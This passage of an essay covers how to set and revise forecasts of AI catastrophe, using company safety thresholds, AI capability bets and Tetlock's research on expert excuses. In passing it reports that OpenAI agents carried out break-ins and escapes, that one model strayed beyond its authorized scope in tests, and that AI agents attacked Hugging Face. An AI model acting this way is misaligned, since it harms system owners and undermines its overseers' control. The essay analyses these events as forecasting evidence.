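A useful way to grade such news is by what happens to a company that goes back on its word. A company that goes back on a statement faces no consequences, one that breaks a voluntary commitment may lose some trust, and one that breaks an enforced rule can face a fine or an order to stop. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each grade of news might change the estimate of someone who starts at 20%.

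| What happens by the deadline | Chance if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies call for caution | 90% | 95% | 19% | 33% |
| Companies make voluntary commitments | 45% | 60% | 16% | 26% |
| Governments enforce limits on development | 12% | 30% | 9% | 24% |

On these numbers, a statement should barely change the estimate, though the absence of one would be alarming. The 2023 participants were in roughly this position. They saw the statement, which was the likely outcome, and one of them responded as if it were the enforced limit.

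News from the autumn of 2026 fell into all three grades. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). These were mostly statements, but Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged to match that.

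On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. Someone who had written "I'll lower my estimate if the US government and the leading companies sign a safety agreement" would have had to lower it that day, though many people who wrote that would have meant a stronger agreement.

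The state laws do bind companies, but mainly to describe what they are doing. Anthropic explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each company writes its own framework, which can be separate from its main safety policy. Anthropic meets the requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses criticisms from the advocate Nathan Calvin, who considers that framework weaker than Anthropic's main safety policy and says it contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally.

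A new law can also remove protections. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. The blogger thezvi judges that the draft was "not clearly superior to passing nothing" for that reason. Passing that bill would count as good news under the tripwire "if Congress passes a law on advanced AI", whatever it replaced. A better tripwire would require a specific power to be in force, such as a regulator's power to block a company from training or releasing a model.

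### Safety thresholds as tripwires

Companies have been writing something like tripwires since 2023. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, consisted of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, notes that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Like a personal tripwire, such a commitment sets the response to an observation in advance, though the response is an action rather than a new estimate.

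The system worked at least once, in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the safeguards it called ASL-3, mainly to keep its models from being used to make chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop better filters. It also admits that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

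The thresholds also moved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of changes since 2023, and some of them would have undone a tripwire that borrowed the company's wording:

- In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, the ability that the METR question asks about, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would no longer require stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it first described, didn't warrant them.
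- In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that theft by the few capable employees hardly affected the risks in question.
- In July 2026 it clarified its threshold for automated research, which models can cross by doubling the pace of AI progress. If AI tools sped up research dramatically while other obstacles slowed it by as much, so that overall progress stayed constant, the threshold would not count as crossed.

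All three changes made the policy easier to satisfy, though each has a sensible reason. For example, Anthropic cares about research automation because improvement could run away, and constant progress isn't runaway. But a person who had decided in 2023 to worry when a model crossed Anthropic's replication threshold would have lost that test within about a year.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued that if one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace. It now promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched those measures. It says it would strongly consider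 pausing in other cases too.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads may seldom apply. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the situations has arisen.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. People who had read the 2023 text closely should therefore have seen a rewrite as a real possibility, and changed their estimate of catastrophe only a little when it came. Those who had thought the pledge was binding had more to correct, though part of that was their understanding of what Anthropic had promised.

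OpenAI offers the clearest case of a company declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, it said it would halt development at the Critical level of cyber ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) reports that on August 7 the company announced it could not rule out that level for GPT-6 Astra, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company restarted its largest planned training run on August 28 and declared Astra Critical on September 1. It began releasing the model on September 3, with the full cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers.

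A reader of the 2025 framework could fairly have expected OpenAI to keep a Critical model in the laboratory for longer than two days after the declaration. OpenAI could answer that it paused, strengthened its controls and restricted access, as it had promised. Both readings are reasonable because the company decides when its safeguards are adequate. Anyone who planned to update their estimate based on whether a company honors its Critical threshold needed to decide in 2025 whether a restricted release would count as honoring it.

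News that a company has reached a safety threshold may also omit the details needed to update an estimate. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish site, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its safety framework in November, shortly before its stock market listing. The activation could mean a new safeguard or an extra review, which would justify different updates.

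### Rewriting a commitment of one's own

People who keep personal tripwires will also want to revise them, and they can learn from the companies' experience. When Anthropic wasn't sure whether a model had passed a threshold, it introduced the safeguards anyway, but it acknowledged in February that this uncertainty weakened its case for persuading others. Likewise, a person can prepare for a danger they aren't sure has arrived without raising their estimate as if it had.

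Setting an estimate in advance for an unclear result also helps. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% might expect a 20% chance that a threshold is clearly crossed by the deadline, a 40% chance that the evidence is ambiguous, and a 40% chance that the threshold clearly isn't crossed. Their estimates after these results could be 35%, 20% and 12.5%, which average to 20% when weighted by the chance of each result. Without an estimate for the ambiguous case, they will have to count an ambiguous result as a "yes" or a "no" after seeing it, and can choose whichever they prefer.

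When a goal is revised, its original wording should be kept. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the company's former safety goals as first written. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for doing so. It gave a target date of January 1, 2027, and reported "moderate confidence" of success. In October it announced that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September.

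The date, the stated confidence and the preserved wording are worth copying. The weakness is that Anthropic judged the result itself, and the criterion, whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", leaves room for judgment. The company submits some of its broader risk reports to outsiders, and thezvi reports that METR questioned the method of one but agreed that the risk was low.

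A person who rewrites a tripwire should first record the estimate the old version would have required, then explain the change. If the 2023 replication threshold would have raised an estimate to 27%, the note might read "27% under the old rule; staying at 20% because a model at this level can't yet survive outside the laboratory". Such a reason can be good, and the note lets later readers judge it.

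### Why a pause cuts both ways

A company that pauses shows that it is willing to stop, but usually also that it had a reason to. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed its agents' break-ins and escapes, and in September it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). After these events, one person might reasonably raise their estimate of catastrophe and another might reasonably lower it.

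The answer is to estimate two likelihood ratios and multiply them:

ratio for the pause = ratio for the problem × ratio for stopping once there is a problem

Take someone at 20% who thinks that a serious problem will come to light within a year in 80% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 50% of the others. The ratio for the problem is 1.6, which is bad news. This person also thinks that the company, having found a problem, would pause in 25% of the catastrophic futures and 50% of the others. The ratio for stopping is 0.5, which is good news. The product is 0.8, so a pause should lower the estimate slightly. Listing every outcome shows what the person should be watching for:

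| Outcome | Chance if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious problem comes to light | 20% | 50% | 9.1% |
| A problem comes to light and the company pauses | 20% | 25% | 16.7% |
| A problem comes to light and the company carries on | 60% | 25% | 37.5% |

Weighted by probability, these average to 20%. A pause lowers the estimate, though less than a quiet year does, and a known problem with no pause raises it. Other numbers could reverse the effect of a pause. If companies paused after a problem in 40% of the catastrophic futures, the ratio for stopping would be 0.8, the product would be 1.28, and a pause would raise the estimate to 24%.

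Splitting the ratio also prevents counting the same event twice. A person who raised their estimate from 20% to 28.6% after learning of the attack on Hugging Face has already applied the ratio of 1.6. When OpenAI paused in August, only the ratio of 0.5 was left to apply, which lowers the estimate to 16.7%. After another incident on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. This is a new problem and a new response, and it suggests the August pause had not fixed everything.

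Anthropic's November delay comes closer to testing only the willingness to stop. The company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted this. If that is right, the delay is little evidence of a problem, so that likelihood ratio is close to 1. A modest likelihood ratio of 0.7 for the willingness to stop would then lower a 20% estimate to about 15%.

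There are reasons to apply less than that. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers this typical of the industry, but it is still a problem of a kind. The delay was short, and investors were watching the company ahead of its listing. Thezvi reports that in an earlier exchange with Calvin, Amodei defended Anthropic by listing costly decisions it had made, and acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

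The delay also shows that a company's promises and behavior can move in different directions. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in February, then delayed a model in November without being obliged to. An observer would have to track both its policies and its actions to see that it chose to delay this model and that it is now freer not to stop next time.

### Stating the direction beforehand

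The participants in the 2023 study disagreed about which way such events should move them. Rosenberg and colleagues counted how many would become more or less worried after each one:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: more worried | Less worried | No change | Skeptical: more worried | Less worried | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government implements at least 5 of 12 listed AI policies | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
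| At least 4 of the same 12 policies are in progress | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Enforced international agreements pause AI research for six months | 0 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| An international body that includes the US and China checks compliance with AI standards | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

The first two rows describe almost the same event, but all 11 concerned participants found one reassuring, while four of the five who answered found the other worrying. The difference may come from haste, since they spent about an hour on the version with five policies and about ten minutes on the version with four, or from a mistake in recording the answers. But it can also be coherent to worry about a new law or institution. Governments seldom act before something frightens them, so a person who learns only that the US and China have built a joint body might infer that something has frightened them.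 Participants may have been thinking about the cause of the event in the quick version and its effect in the longer one.

A commitment should name the cause as well as the event. It could have separate entries for a pause after a disclosed incident, a pause without an incident, and an incident with no pause within 30 days. It also needs a way to tell these cases apart without relying on the company's explanation, such as checking whether an outside investigator or a victim reported an incident in the previous three months.

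The same approach works for governments. James, one of the skeptics, compared people to an immune system: an AI that does something bad will trigger a response, so a bad event alone is no reason to raise an estimate. James also described a "warning paradox", in which the worry of safety researchers is part of the reason to be optimistic. Riley, in the concerned group, answered that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that governments had responded badly to climate change despite widespread alarm. The two views make different predictions about how long a response should take after a serious incident, and the summer of 2026 provided one. A tripwire could read:

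"By 31 July 2027, the US government or the EU will have a rule in force, adopted after the attack on Hugging Face, that lets it stop a company from training or releasing an advanced AI model."

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of a rule by the end of July at 30% might write down 13% if the rule appears and 23% if it doesn't. A person who shares James's view should think the rule more likely than that, and so should raise their estimate of the risk further if July ends without one.

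## What people did when their own tests came in

The deadline for a rule that could stop a training run is July 2027, but several older tests of people's expectations about AI already have results. Some people had promised to change their estimates and had to decide whether to do so. Others conceded that a forecast had failed but did not change their estimate of catastrophe. The rest disputed the test.

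### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school mathematicians. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold.

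The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to this result and to the scores AI reached on three other tests:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
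| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that one surprise probably explains all four results. The combined ratio is therefore much nearer to that of a single row than to about 65, the product of all four, which would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understand AI better.

Across all 38 questions that had resolved, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps the experts expect technology to move faster than the superforecasters do, which helped their AI forecasts but hurt their climate forecasts. Anyone who had planned to side with the more accurate group needed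 to say beforehand whether they would compare accuracy on AI questions or on all questions.

The institute found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. According to 80,000 Hours, the experts had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% on average and the superforecasters at 0.38%. The institute used risk estimates people gave in 2022, so its comparison can't show whether the gold medal changed anyone's estimate.

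### A forecast with the update attached

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written in February 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in advance how much an AI winning Olympiad gold would change his estimates. He gave an 8% chance that this would happen at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. He wrote that if he lost, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might go from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI abilities instead of a gradual climb, might go from 30% to 50%.

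The averaging rule also committed him to lowering his estimates slightly if no AI won gold, to 23.7% for transformative AI and 28.3% for a hard takeoff, but he didn't mention these decreases.

The discussion under Christiano's post records that he conceded after the 2025 results, but it gives no new estimate for 2040. It would also be hard to say what a new one should be. He had written that if a system won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". That happened, since gold came only in 2025 and neither company's system solved problem 6. He had given no number for that case, so 28% and 38% would both be consistent with what he wrote.

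Part of the update should also have come before the contest. On the page for Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. At one point before the results, traders there put the chance of gold at 45%. Someone who agreed with them and kept Christiano's conditional estimates should already have put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 31% (0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 23.7%). The medal would then have added only nine points. A person who doesn't update until a tripwire resolves will have the wrong estimate in the meantime, and will be more surprised by the result than they should be.

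After Christiano conceded, one reader remarked that he had lost track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement. Three and a half years had passed, long enough to forget this even though the numbers were in writing.

### Conceding the forecast

When ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan saw no reason for excitement. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics who later called the case for doom unfalsifiable, wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that this attitude prompted him to propose a bet. Barnett wins if an AI gets A's on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029.

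GPT-4 soon took the same midterm and got an A. Caplan wondered whether it had been lucky or had seen the exam in its training data, so he gave it an exam from a new course with no earlier exams to learn from. It got an A again, with the highest score. Caplan called this "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

He had written down what would settle the bet, but not how much an A should change his 95% estimate. Suppose he had given AI a 5% chance of being the exception, and had thought such quick success 50% likely if it was and 10% likely if it wasn't. Two A's, treated as one piece of evidence, would then raise the 5% to about 21%, so he could be astonished by GPT-4 and still expect AI to disappoint. Because he didn't say before the exam how much an A should change his estimate, nobody can tell whether he changed it too little.

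In April 2022, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, another of the three critics, offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of several AI milestones would arrive before 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the milestones, which include a score above 80% on every task in MMLU and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. One of the two later wrote on Manifold that they would probably lose because "my AI timelines were simply too long". The bettor added that they had not noticed they would lose if existing trends simply continued.

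By late 2025, Barnett and Besiroglu were arguing that developers can make AI safe by finding and fixing faults. This is consistent with their concession, because when powerful AI arrives is a different question from what it will do. But if AI arrives sooner, developers have fewer rounds of repair before the systems become dangerous, so anyone who relies on such repairs should become at least slightly more worried on learning that their timelines were too long.

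Losing a bet does not necessarily change what the loser believes. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the winner recounts that his opponent, Michael Vassar, had emailed to ask how winning such bets could be turned into "people actually updating".

### When the risk estimate can stay put

A person whose capability forecast turns out wrong can rightly leave their p(doom) almost unchanged if it rested little on that forecast. Suppose someone shares Christiano's numbers for a hard takeoff and thinks catastrophe is 30% likely with one and 15% likely without (the last two figures are invented). Their estimate of catastrophe is 19.5%. After an Olympiad gold, their chance of a hard takeoff goes up by 20 points, but their estimate of catastrophe goes up by only three, to 22.5%. The median participants in both 2023 groups would have changed their estimates even less, since they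 already expected AI to surpass people at most work this century.

Other people's estimates depend heavily on AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that asked LEAP, the institute's panel of AI experts, for the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose a panelist gives those median answers, considers only those two scenarios, and raises their chance of rapid progress from 20% to 35% after a run of surprising results. To be consistent, they should then raise their estimate of catastrophe from 3.6% to 4.8%.

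The panel's forecasts of AI's impact have risen on average. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an average rise of 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Individuals moved in both directions, with 15% rising and 11% falling by more than a level. The survey on catastrophe has no earlier answers to compare with, so it is unclear whether the panel's estimates of the risk rose too.

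Some failed forecasts that have nothing to do with AI's abilities matter more for risk. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, collected forecasts for 2025 and compared them with the results. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on benchmarks, expected too little revenue growth, and expected the public to care about AI more than it did. Three of the concerned participants in 2023 had lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk. People who reason this way should give the miss on public attention more weight than any benchmark. The group also revises its own timelines regularly. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August, made them slightly shorter, but that update is about when advanced AI will arrive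 rather than how dangerous it will be.

Winning a capability bet doesn't make the winner right about doom. Mikhail Samin, who in 2023 had put the chance of AI winning an Olympiad gold by 2027 above 70%, noted sadly after the result that he was equally confident AI would kill everyone. Christiano first wrote that if he lost, somebody who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should now give Yudkowsky twice his weight. For a person who averages two experts, one at 20% and the other at 99%, that would raise the estimate from 59.5% to 72.7%. A commenter proposed a factor of more like 1.05, which would raise it to 60.5%. Christiano moved his suggestion to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither man had thought carefully about the Olympiad.

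### Disputing the test

After AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao listed ways to make an Olympiad easier without appearing to. An organizer could give contestants days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, let six students work together, or let them submit only the best of many attempts. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) recounts that Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result if the company had not disclosed its method beforehand.

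Christiano had dealt with most of these worries before the contest. His rules on Manifold gave the system four and a half hours for each day's problems. People could translate a problem into formal language, as long as this didn't make it easier for a human. A company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won. He would normally accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Olympiad coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's. Tao's doubts still applied to comparisons between the two systems, but they gave Christiano no reason to withhold the concession.

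Others accepted the result but denied that it showed much. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything AI had managed. That is a good objection, and Christiano had partly foreseen it. He thought a more traditional theorem-proving program could win gold in the 10 to 20% of years when the problems happened to suit it. He included the clause about the hardest problems so that a lucky year would not count in full.

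In late 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel forecast that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than their combined total. This is a fair reason to treat the jump as smaller than it looks, but the question was about the best score, and the forecasters were wrong about that by about four years.

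A rule written in advance sometimes excludes a memorable event. In a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, the LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released. A panelist who wanted to claim the forecast had come true would have had to dispute wording they had read before the event.

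In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, which has a stake in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024 while the machines kept improving. The objection is sound, and a contest against live humans can address it. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. They still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually, and the sample is too small to call the two groups equal, but the result against live humans is close to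 the one Good Judgment disputed.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, August 2026) quotes its author's 2025 statement that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He writes that this was probably true at the time, but he now thinks AI agents are close. He works with a company that makes them. He never attached a number to the 2025 claim, but he left it where readers could compare it with his new view.

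Caplan handled his doubts about GPT-4 best. He had a suspicion that would have let him ignore its first A, and he tested that suspicion with a second exam.

### Why nobody can collect on doom

Betting on doom itself doesn't work. If the catastrophe happens, the winner can't collect, and if it doesn't, the bet stays open until the deadline. If the estimate is about 2100, most bettors will be dead by then. Christiano and Yudkowsky had this problem in 2022. They looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could risk his reputation too, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky suggested that the world economy would not double within any four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. They would have had to agree on an arbitrary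 sign that the end was close enough to pay out.

If the skeptic pays first, a bet on AI catastrophe becomes a loan. Suppose the skeptic hands over $100 today and the believer returns $150 in five years if everyone is still alive. The believer is then borrowing at 8.4% a year. A believer who can borrow from a bank at 5% would do better to borrow there, because the bank can't collect after the end of the world either. The skeptic should like the deal at almost any p(doom), since savings in an account would be just as worthless after a catastrophe. So the terms they agree on depend on how badly each of them wants cash, and perhaps on how much the skeptic trusts the believer to repay, but not on what either thinks about AI.

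People bet on proxies, such as world output. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, who has long funded work on AI risk. Karnofsky gets $5,000 if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan gets $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky breaks even if the chance of either extreme is one in six, so he presumably thinks it is higher and Caplan thinks it is lower.

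The bet is a reasonable test of whether the next two decades will be extraordinary, but not of whether they will be terrible. Someone should take Karnofsky's side whether they give a boom 20% and a collapse 1% or the reverse, though in the second case they would value the winnings less. If output quadruples in 2040, Karnofsky wins, even though a person who feared catastrophe may have been wrong.

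Proxy bets can test the beliefs that feed into a p(doom) and show over time whose view of AI predicts better. Christiano called the Olympiad question a brute test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and doubted that it was much evidence about whether AI progress is smooth. He also thinks that worldviews usually aren't falsified "so much as modestly undermined". He wanted a larger portfolio of bets, which seems right if the bets don't all depend on the same surprise, as the four AI results of the 2022 tournament probably did.

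### Alarm that a person can see coming

Carlsmith argued in 2023 that if a person can foresee being alarmed by a development, their estimate today should already reflect that alarm. His GPT-6 example can now be checked, because the model exists. Someone who wrote 42% in 2023, as he recommended, and who counts GPT-6 Astra as "scary smart" would now raise their estimate by eight points, to 50%. Someone who had casually said 10% would have to raise theirs by forty points because of a development they had expected all along.

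The LEAP experts' conditional estimates allow the same check today. Someone who gives rapid progress a 60% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, has an overall estimate of 6.8%. If they say 3% when asked directly, their own numbers imply that their estimate will rise, on average, once they learn how fast progress is.

It is hard to tell whether a series of past updates was foreseeable. In a much-shared record of public forecasts for when an AI would win an Olympiad gold, the median date fell from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, then to 2028 and 2026, before the medal came in 2025. When something happens earlier than most people expected, even good forecasts have to move earlier, so the pattern on one question is weak evidence that forecasters should have seen the change coming. The evidence is stronger when forecasts miss in the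 same direction on several questions, as they did on all four AI tests in the 2022 tournament.

Forecasts over a single year seem to have improved since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast in a survey was close on most benchmarks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extended the existing trend. People who keep a record of their own forecasts can check whether they also tend to guess too low. If eight of their ten forecasts of AI progress were too low, another low forecast is partly foreseeable, and they should raise both their next capability forecast and the part of their p(doom) that depends on it.

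### Whether people move by the amount they wrote

Nobody appears to have tested whether people change their estimates of AI catastrophe in the way they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues have left that test until their questions resolve, and most of the cruxes that Rosenberg and colleagues collected are due to resolve in 2030. Christiano's promise is the closest to a finished case, but it has no published outcome.

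Researchers can test whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute has put the ultimate question from the interview study on Metaculus, together with four of its most informative indicators, and forecasters can give a pair of conditional forecasts for each indicator. When an indicator resolves, researchers can compare those conditional forecasts with the forecasters' new estimates. The series stays open until July 2100, but the test doesn't need the ultimate question to resolve, because it doesn't measure whether the forecasts were accurate.

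A faster version could use the LEAP panel, whose members answer new questions roughly every month. In April 2026 they estimated the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute could also have asked in April, "What year will you give for AGI if METR reports more than three hours by June?", then asked for the year again in June and compared the answers. Asking only half the panel the first question would show whether writing the answer down changes how much people revise their estimates.

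Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that a new benchmark is due within months. The benchmark will score the accuracy of conditional forecasts, so it won't show whether people keep to the ones they make.

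## How vague commitments escape, and how to write one that can fail

Nobody has compared promised and actual changes in estimates of AI catastrophe, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock made a similar comparison for politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected predictions from experts over almost 20 years. For example, he asked whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election, and had them rate how likely each outcome was. The 284 experts made 28,000 forecasts, according to Tetlock's talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007). Predictions they were 90% confident in came true about 70% of the time, he says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

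The experts also changed their minds too little afterwards. Tetlock calculated how far a surprised expert should have moved, given the odds that expert had placed on the possible outcomes. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the book, Collins reports that "foxes", who combine many small ideas and distrust grand theories, moved about 59% of that distance. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, moved 19%, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way. Someone who had promised to raise their estimate from 20% to 27% if an AI system escaped would raise it to only about 24% if they updated like the average fox, or about 21% if they updated like the average hedgehog.

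### The excuses Tetlock collected

Experts whose forecasts failed often said that the event had almost happened. Some near misses are real, but Collins notes that almost none of the experts made the same allowance for other people whose forecasts failed. Both sides of the AI dispute could use this excuse after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Someone who had predicted a devastating AI attack by 2026 could say that the agents came close, while someone who had predicted no serious incident could say that one better safeguard would have prevented it. Anyone who uses this excuse should be willing to accept it from an opponent.

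Others said that only the timing was off, or that the questions covered too short a period for their theory to prove right. Tetlock replied that the hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about the world's long-run direction. The excuse is still hard to refute for any one person, because some forecasts do come true late.

A third group claimed to have made "the right mistake", since overestimating a danger is better than missing it. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, but the hedgehogs still did worse. The excuse is especially tempting for AI catastrophe, where underestimating the danger could do far more harm than overestimating it. That is a reason to take precautions even at a low probability, as people do when they insure a house against fire, but not to write 30% when the evidence supports 10%.

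CXO Advisory, an investment research site that also summarizes the book, lists bad luck among the defenses. Bad luck is often the correct explanation, since an event with a 30% chance should fail to happen 70% of the time. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who expects to win a battle and loses. One defeat can't show whether the general judged badly or was unlucky, so researchers evaluate many judgments at once. For the same reason, someone who sets only one tripwire can always blame the result on bad luck.

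Finally, some experts changed the subject. In his talk, Tetlock described people who, after being wrong about the Iraq War, answered that the evil of the enemy was still "the main event". Someone whose prediction about AI deception has failed can similarly answer that the companies are still reckless, which may be true but doesn't make the prediction correct.

### Seven faults and their repairs

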